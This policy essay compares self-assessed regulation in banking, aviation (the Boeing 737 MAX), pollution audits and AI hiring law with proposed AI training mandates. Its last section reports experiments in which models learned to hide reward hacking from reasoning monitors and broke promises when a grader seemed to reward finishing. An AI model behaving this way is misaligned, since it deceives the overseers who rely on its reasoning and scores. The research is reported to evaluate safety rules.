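Banks have to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Under the standard approach, the amount depends on which fixed category the borrower is in. The international rules known as Basel II also allow a bank to use its own statistical model instead, if the supervisor approves it. The model estimates how likely each borrower is to default, which helps determine how much capital the bank needs.

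In its basic form, the capital requirement is 8% × the risk weight × the size of the loan. For a €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100%, the bank must hold €80,000 of capital. If the bank's model lowers the weight to 50%, it must hold only €40,000 and can use the rest to support more lending. The supervisor therefore relies on the bank for a number that the bank would like to be low.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved to using their own risk models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under those models with loans under the standard rule. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more.

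An earlier draft, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. If a model predicted that 15 of 1,000 borrowers would default, the true number would be 20 to 25. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than loans under the standard rule, but significantly lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans. This suggests they knew about a risk that their reported estimates understated, which is hard to explain as honest error.

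These findings show that banks used the discretion the rule gave them, but not that they had won over their supervisors. The supervisors may instead have been unable to tell whether a low estimate was wrong.

Large banks gained from the reform at the expense of small ones. A likely reason is that building a risk model is largely a fixed cost. This supports the objection that regulation favors incumbents, though critics usually have a different kind of rule in mind. Here the flexible option, which let a firm use its own method, helped the large firms.

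Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total lending, however risky the loans. But because a safe loan and a risky one then require the same capital, a bank has a reason to prefer the risky one, which pays more interest. Regulators introduced risk models partly to solve that problem.

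California's AI law resembles the model-based approach because a developer chooses its own tests and reports its own assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that underestimated the risk would be harder to catch than a bank that did the same. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to count the defaults, but if a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the true chance was 1 in 100, decades would still probably pass without one.

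### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, an internal organization of 1,500 people did this work, and the FAA office that dealt with it had 47 staff (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

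The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. False readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, first in Indonesia in October 2018 and then in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

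Boeing had a commercial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more. The committee's staff reconstructed most of the events below from Boeing's internal documents. The last comes from the criminal charge the Department of Justice brought against Boeing.

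| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds | No evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | An employee acting for the FAA agrees; no evidence that the agency heard of it |
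| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA officials agree to the removal without knowing of the redesign |
| June 2016 | An employee acting for the FAA raises concerns about false sensor readings | The employee does not pass them on |
| January 2017 | An employee asks the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on pilot training | The final report omits it |

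The certification documents had serious gaps. Boeing did not submit documents on the 2016 redesign, according to the trade publication AIN (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set the level of pilot training did not. Gates reports that the safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. An international panel found that MCAS was not evaluated as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

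After the first crash, FAA staff reexamined the assessment and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from it how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the second aircraft crashed.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general nevertheless concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which makes the MAX one of the clearest examples of the paper-compliance objection. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review panel, makes the general point that as systems become more complex, rules are less likely to cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

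But Boeing did not comply with everything. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. After learning in 2017 that the alert was faulty, Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft, most of them without a working alert. The Department of Justice also charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government, and Boeing settled the charge for $2.5 billion in January 2021 (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*). Better required documents might have exposed the danger, but only if Boeing had filled them in honestly.

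The House committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote, blames "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, separately found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

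Much of the rest looks more like deception and understaffing than capture. A company can mislead an agency that has not taken its side. The international panel emphasized that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The distinction affects the remedy, because more engineers and a duty to disclose test results would help an agency that doesn't know enough but would do little for one whose managers overrule its engineers.

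The 2021 settlement gave Boeing another management duty, to run a compliance and ethics programme, but this did not reliably solve the problem either. In 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the programme adequately.

### How the rules favoured an old design

Boeing also benefited from a rule that lets a manufacturer modifying an approved design keep unaffected parts under older safety requirements, while new aircraft have to meet the latest ones. This benefit did not depend on anyone deceiving or influencing the FAA during the MAX project. Some of the requirements for the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA first certified the 737. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, after the company argued that it would be impractical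 and expensive. A newcomer with a new design could not have relied on either concession in the same way.

An AI law could create a similar advantage by requiring a training step for every new model but not for updates to an approved one. A laboratory with an approved model might then change it piece by piece for years, while a start-up would have to complete the step before its first release. The international panel thought the aviation rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect or interactions between new and old systems. Updates to a language model could cause the same problem, since training it for one purpose can change its behaviour in other areas.

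### Drug approval and familiarity

Familiarity with a firm can also speed up approval, as Carpenter showed with a model of a neutral agency. In the model, evidence about a drug arrives gradually, and at each moment the agency either approves the drug or waits to learn more. Approving a dangerous drug harms patients and the agency's reputation, and is hard to undo, but waiting brings pressure from patients who need the drug. The agency approves once the likely value of further evidence no longer justifies the delay.

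A simplified example shows why an agency's familiarity with a company shortens the wait for drug approval. Suppose the agency will approve a promising drug once it has as much evidence as a trial of 400 patients would provide. A new company has to supply all of it. An established company has earlier drugs from the same factories and research teams, and suppose the agency learns as much from their record as it would from 150 patients. The established company then needs a trial of only 250. If both enrol 50 patients a month, the new company waits eight months and the established company five, although the agency demands the same degree of certainty from both.

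Large companies can gain in the same way, because they submit more products and the agency gets to know them better. Carpenter's model also favours the first company to offer a treatment for a disease, because of political pressure from patients rather than from the company. Patients with no treatment press hard for approval, but they press less once they have one, even if the next drug is better.

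The model shows that such advantages can arise without capture, but it can't show how often they do. Real agencies may know some firms well and also do them favours.

Researchers can sometimes separate the two explanations by comparing how safe products prove to be after approval. An established firm's products should turn out about as safe as those of newcomers that waited longer if officials are relying on sound knowledge, and less safe if they are doing the firm favours. The test is imperfect because a firm whose products are usually excellent could receive favours on its worst ones and still have a good average.

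Examiners' familiarity with law firms does not explain the patent results well. If examiners had trusted a firm for good reason, later inventors would not have cited its patents less, and the examiners would not have trusted it more when firms were hiring. In banking, the defaults show that supervisors were wrong to accept the large banks' estimates, however well they knew the banks.

The FAA's familiarity with the Boeing 737 may have done harm. The agency had been certifying versions of the plane for half a century, and it relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as significant, so the agency did not focus on it. A firm's record is informative only as far as its new product resembles its old ones. An AI regulator should therefore give a laboratory limited credit for its earlier models, because a new model can have dangerous abilities that they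 lacked.

### Similarities and differences with AI training

AI regulators have the same shortage of experts. The European unit that evaluates models began enforcement with fewer staff than the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Developers also know things that officials can't easily discover, much as Boeing knew how slowly its test pilot had reacted. Many of the people best able to judge a training run work for a laboratory or could, often for far more than a government can pay. The patent study suggests that the prospect of such a job could affect officials' decisions, but nobody has yet measured the effect at an AI regulator. Direct influence on AI policy is a separate matter, and lobbying records are better evidence of it.

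A mandated training step would help with some of these problems, because it leaves inspectors less room to be lenient and gives the developer less opportunity to choose a risk measure that makes it look safer, as the banks did.

Requiring developers to file a description of their training filter would not prevent the kind of gap that opened between Boeing's filings and its aircraft when it redesigned MCAS. Suppose a developer files its description in January, then relaxes the filter's cutoff in March because it is removing useful biology papers. Unless the law requires an update, the description will be out of date, even though it was accurate when filed. After the crashes, the inspector general recommended new procedures for manufacturers to tell the FAA about any change to their safety assessments.

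AI also differs from these fields in ways that make favouritism harder to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to study, whereas a regulator of frontier developers might make a few dozen a year. At the patent office's grant rates, a researcher would need roughly 475 decisions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The harm may also be harder to observe. A plane crash is public, and a bank eventually knows which borrowers defaulted, but investigators may never learn that a language model helped someone plan an attack.

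China's filing system, with more than 1,200 services on file, is a possible exception. It also lets companies assess themselves, as Boeing's employees did on the FAA's behalf. A researcher could test whether older companies complete the process faster, but would need application dates and records of failed applications as well as the published list of successes. Even then, a shorter wait for older companies could be due to familiarity rather than capture, so the researcher would also have to test whether their models were less safe.

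Europe and the United States have no general system for approving models before release, so their regulators have had less opportunity to become familiar with particular laboratories. Licensing proposals modelled on drug approval would give them more. AI regulators have one advantage over the FAA, which could compare Boeing with few other makers of large passenger jets. Several laboratories train frontier models with broadly similar methods, so officials who doubt one company's account of what a filter can do could ask its rivals.

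## Audits and field experiments on whether compliance records match conduct

Boeing's paperwork for the 737 MAX left out the most important facts, but a single disaster can't show how often compliance records mislead. Researchers have to check records from many firms against what those firms did to find out.

Audits and field experiments can reveal three kinds of failure. A firm may produce no record, a false record, or an accurate record of useless work. In the third case, for example, a developer might truthfully report that it had paid people to rate a model's jokes. Fines can deal with missing records and independent checks can expose false ones, but neither helps if the required work achieves nothing.

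### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on false records comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly if they no longer depended on the factories they audited (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

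Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close factories that filed none.

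A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. The industry then sued to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but it lost.

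The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
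- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the colleges' results.

The other factories stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | System | Auditors' reports | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
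| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Old | about 85% | about 56% |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | New | about 67% | about 62% |
| Readings of particles in chimney gas just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | Old | 73% | 19% |
| Readings of particles in chimney gas just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, while the colleges found readings scattered far above and far below it. The cluster alone would not prove cheating, because factories might clean up exactly as much as the law requires, or the industry might have used regulatory capture to obtain a limit that most factories could just meet. But in either case the colleges would have found the same cluster. Auditors had apparently reported narrow passes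 even for some very clean factories, probably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

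Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where it found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above 10 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to change, even if its pollution was reported honestly.

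Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group also submitted no audit in each year of the trial. Some had a good reason, such as having changed their products, but especially dirty factories under the old system appear to have avoided filing, so a regulator that read only submitted audits would have missed some of the worst polluters.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. It also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors in a longer trial. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

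AI developers face a similar conflict of interest when they choose and pay their own assessors, or when they assess themselves, as China's standard allows. Chinese officials, who hold the assessment reports, could look for a cluster of results just above the 96% pass rate for training data. They would then need to draw fresh samples from the same data, because honest developers could also produce a cluster by filtering only until they pass. The colleges in Gujarat could re-measure a chimney that was still smoking, but officials could check a finished training run this way only if the developer had kept the data.

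### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion decisions to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the auditor divides 40 by 50 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.8 for women. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Like a rule that mandates a training step, the law requires a procedure but not a particular result.

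In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer may not use such software or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Two companies could use the same program and have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers gave its scores. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it did not.

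An employer might also be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that industry lobbying shaped how the law defines the software it covers. If the lobbying moved the definition against the public interest, this would be an example of corrosive capture making paper compliance easier.

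A training rule could create the same problem if it applied only to models that their developers judged capable of giving substantial help with weapons. If a developer filed no record, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the law. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue leave developers much less room to exempt themselves.

Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which people who work in auditing said that many of these tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the software in New York.

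The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad audit results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of having to pay the full amount, withholding the result has an expected cost of about $11,000. If publishing a bad result brings a 5% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case, publishing has an expected cost of $50,000. That employer will withhold the result, while an employer with a good result doesn't face the same risk and will publish. Even if each published audit is accurate, together they would make the software in use look better than it is.

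### Accurate audits of the wrong thing

Gerchick and colleagues examined the contents of the audits. They spent hundreds of hours searching and collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

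They judged the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, an acceptable ratio of 0.84. Of another 50 applicants who do not state their sex, it selects 15 of the 30 men and none of the 20 women. With everyone included, the program has selected 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7. An auditor could leave out those 50 applicants and report 0.84 without making an arithmetical error. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could have ratios below 0.8 once the missing applicants are counted.

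The required statistic may also have little to do with how an employer uses the software. For programs that score applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each above the median but men in all of the top 10 places. The ratio between the two groups' shares is 1.0, which indicates parity, but an employer that interviews only the top 10 will interview no women. A more honest auditor wouldn't help, because the result is already accurate and the test itself is nearly useless. An audit of the specimen rule on human feedback could fail in the same way.

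### How the city enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

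These were potential problems rather than proven violations, but the gap is too large for a few close calls to explain. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure rules work only if an agency has the expertise and capacity to check what firms disclose. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had some of that expertise.

The department also relied on complaints to find violations, a weak method because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software made the decision. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their software.

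A rule that required laboratories to filter training data would probably be even harder to enforce through complaints. Job applicants at least know that they applied, but almost nobody outside a laboratory would have reason to suspect that it had skipped a filter.

### What developers disclose about training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or filtered it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law does not seem to be limited to developers of large models and may cover companies that substantially modify another developer's model. Small firms therefore have to comply too, though writing a summary should cost them far less than writing a safety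 framework.

The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their summaries by January 1, though the level of detail varied. xAI instead sued California, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so at least three large developers complied without the threat of a specific fine. This is better than New York's record, but publishing a general summary also carries less risk than publishing evidence of possible discrimination.

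*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the dataset summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds them too vague to change what developers do. It attributes this partly to the law, which requires descriptions too general for its apparent purposes. For example, a person who learns that a dataset contains personal information still doesn't know whether it contains theirs. Likewise, a developer can truthfully write that it filtered out harmful material without revealing how much the filter removed.

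A false summary would also be hard to detect from outside. A model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only some of it. So a model's failure to recite a paper on nerve agents does not prove that the filter removed that paper from the training data.

Shen and colleagues describe several kinds of access that would allow better checks. The least intrusive lets an outsider submit a document and learn only whether it is in the training data. An inspector could use this to test a filter by submitting 200 papers that it should have removed. If 150 were still in the data, the filter would have failed, regardless of what the developer reported in its summary. The method has trouble with partial copies and paraphrases, and the inspector has to know which documents to look for. Inspectors would catch more with full access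 to the data, but developers treat their data as a trade secret, and some of it is personal.

Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that transparency, as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, declined after an initial improvement. The index scores developers on how much they reveal, and ten of its indicators concern data, including size, composition and filtering. A low score on these means the public lacks a record, but the data may still be safe, since a developer might filter carefully and keep its methods secret, partly to avoid helping people get around them.

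### Safety frameworks that change without notice

The American frontier AI laws bind developers mainly to their own safety frameworks, which developers can rewrite, so compliance depends on what a framework says at the time. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but does not require it to list what changed.

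Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, he checked whether the developer disclosed it in its own account of the revision. Developers clearly identified about 36% of these changes. They mentioned another 34% only vaguely, for example by naming the type of commitment but not saying whether it had become stronger or weaker, and left out the remaining 30%.

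Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Suppose a company's framework says that it "will filter" documents on dangerous pathogens out of its training data, and a new version says that it "may filter" them. The company announces only that it has updated the framework's section on safeguards, so few people notice the change. It then trains a model without the filter, and an auditor correctly reports that it followed its framework.

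Developers have also replaced files without changing the version label or the web address. Zhu found nine cases in which a document's text depended on when it was downloaded, even though its name stayed the same. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to explain revisions closely follows the wording of SB 53. The framework's list of changes covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers can't check the list against them.

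None of this proves that anyone violated SB 53. Some of the revisions predate the law, and the law doesn't require the list of changes that Zhu found missing. The new texts are public, so anyone who saved the old version can compare the two. A company may also drop or weaken a commitment but keep the practice.

A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, reviewed about a third of the results individually. No second person coded the changes independently. The rules counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the share of weakened commitments. The finding that developers leave many changes out of their accounts is more secure than the finding about weakened commitments because it does not depend on that rule.

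Frameworks describe what a company plans to do, and outsiders can study them closely because they are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that detailed public assessments can help regulators judge whether frameworks meet legal requirements. But checking whether a developer followed its framework requires access to its training logs and test results. The Illinois audits could provide that access from 2028, but if developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the ones hired by factories in Gujarat.

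### When companies police themselves

Some companies go further than the law requires. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision that shows every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic's marked-up copy was reliable, but it shows edits to a document, not how the company trains its models.

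Employers can also comply without leaving a record. One employer in the New York survey said it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city to comply with Local Law 144, though it still used the software elsewhere. A search of its website would have found no audit. Studies that count documents will miss such cases and may make a rule look less effective than it is.

Paperwork inside technology companies seems only loosely connected to real changes. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at such companies. Many had set up standard documents and review procedures, but these often failed to change the product because the staff had no authority over it. This fits Edelman's account of symbolic compliance.

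The interviews also contain evidence in favour of regulation. Ethics staff had more success persuading product teams when they could argue that a change would help the company comply with the law or improve the product. Twenty-six interviews can't show how common this is, and people may overstate their own influence. But they suggest that a mandated training step could help laboratory staff who already want to do the work, because a manager under pressure to release a model could no longer treat it as optional. It would help them less with dangers that the rule did not name.

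## Experiments on whether a completed training step makes a model safer

A developer could carry out a training step and document it truthfully without making the model safer, much as New York's bias audits were accurate but uninformative. In experiments, different training steps have had very different effects. Penalizing a model for reasoning that mentions cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Removing dangerous documents from the training data, by contrast, leaves a model knowing much less about what they contain.

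### A penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

When developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, it sometimes finds a shortcut, such as code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often mention the shortcut in their written reasoning before using it, so an obvious remedy is to penalize such reasoning.

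*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

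Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a fixed number of tasks at the start of training. It would have left 11 of them undisclosed. If shortcuts then became 26% more common, it would take 126 by the end and leave 46 undisclosed. The number of undisclosed shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, even though a simple count of suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement.

If a law had required this penalty, the compliance record could have contained the penalty's code, logs showing that it ran throughout training, and a chart showing a 61% drop in hacking terms. An inspector could have confirmed every item. But staff who relied on the written reasoning to catch shortcuts would have missed more than one in three, up from about one in nine.

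The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because models can also get better at finding shortcuts as training goes on.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and used a second model to check its reasoning for signs of cheating. The second model caught most of the cheating when the reasoning wasn't penalized. When they penalized the reasoning that the second model flagged, the first model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

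Dragan and Popa's example helps explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But a legislator drafting a training rule in 2024, before either result, could reasonably have thought such a penalty was a good idea.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also behave well in training for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each answer. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will give the same answers, so you can't tell them apart by their scores.

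In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a large set of invented documents such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a programming exercise in which it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task.

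They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was very honest when honesty appeared to earn a reward and seldom honest otherwise. The same tendency also increased on average across 14 programming tests in which the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

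Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They could not rule out that something else in the invented documents favoured one side. Their measurements also cover a narrow range of tasks, so a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

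The experiment shows why a developer could train a model with human feedback, see its scores rise and still not know what it had learned. It doesn't show that such training fails, because the o3 versions had gone through no safety training. A model that has learned only to please its raters may behave badly when nobody is rating it or when it can fool the rater. Under the specimen rule on human feedback, it would count as compliant, and so would a model that had learned to behave well.

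### Refusal training and its side effects

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its behaviour, although later training can weaken the effect. The AI company Reflection published unusually detailed figures for Beam, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained one version for safety and another for general ability, then trained the final model to imitate both.

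Reinforcement learning made the safety version refuse harmful requests 8.3% more often, in relative terms, but also made it answer harmless ones 10.5% less often. The merging step then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and increased answers to harmless ones by 9.9%, undoing roughly half of the safety gain and restoring most of the lost usefulness. That trade-off may have been worthwhile, but a compliance record that ended with the safety training would have described a more cautious model than the one people downloaded. In Reflection's own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests.

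The same training can also have different effects on different models. When Reflection kept the safety data and method fixed but increased the model from 100 billion to 501 billion weights, unnecessary refusals fell by nearly half, but the larger model's pass rate on harmful requests worsened by 3.1%. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a method tested on one model would work equally well on a model five times the size.

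Fine-tuning can undo the safety training of an open-weight model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, review earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored suppressed abilities at negligible cost. Safety training had left the underlying knowledge in the model. The same training may last longer if a developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders then mostly have to rely on prompts to get around it.

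### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The best evidence for a mandated training step concerns data filtering. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The experiment showed that filtering needs little computing. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

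Their filter worked in two stages. A language model first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

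The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. A small developer could afford this, although paying staff to build and test a new filter would cost more.

The filtered models did no better than chance at completing statements about the removed topics. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. On multiple-choice questions, two methods that suppress knowledge after training did slightly better than the filter.

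Filtering's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, similar to what a business might do with no bad intentions, quickly weakened the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Under the multitask model, a step this useful could be worth requiring even if it took engineers away from some other safety work.

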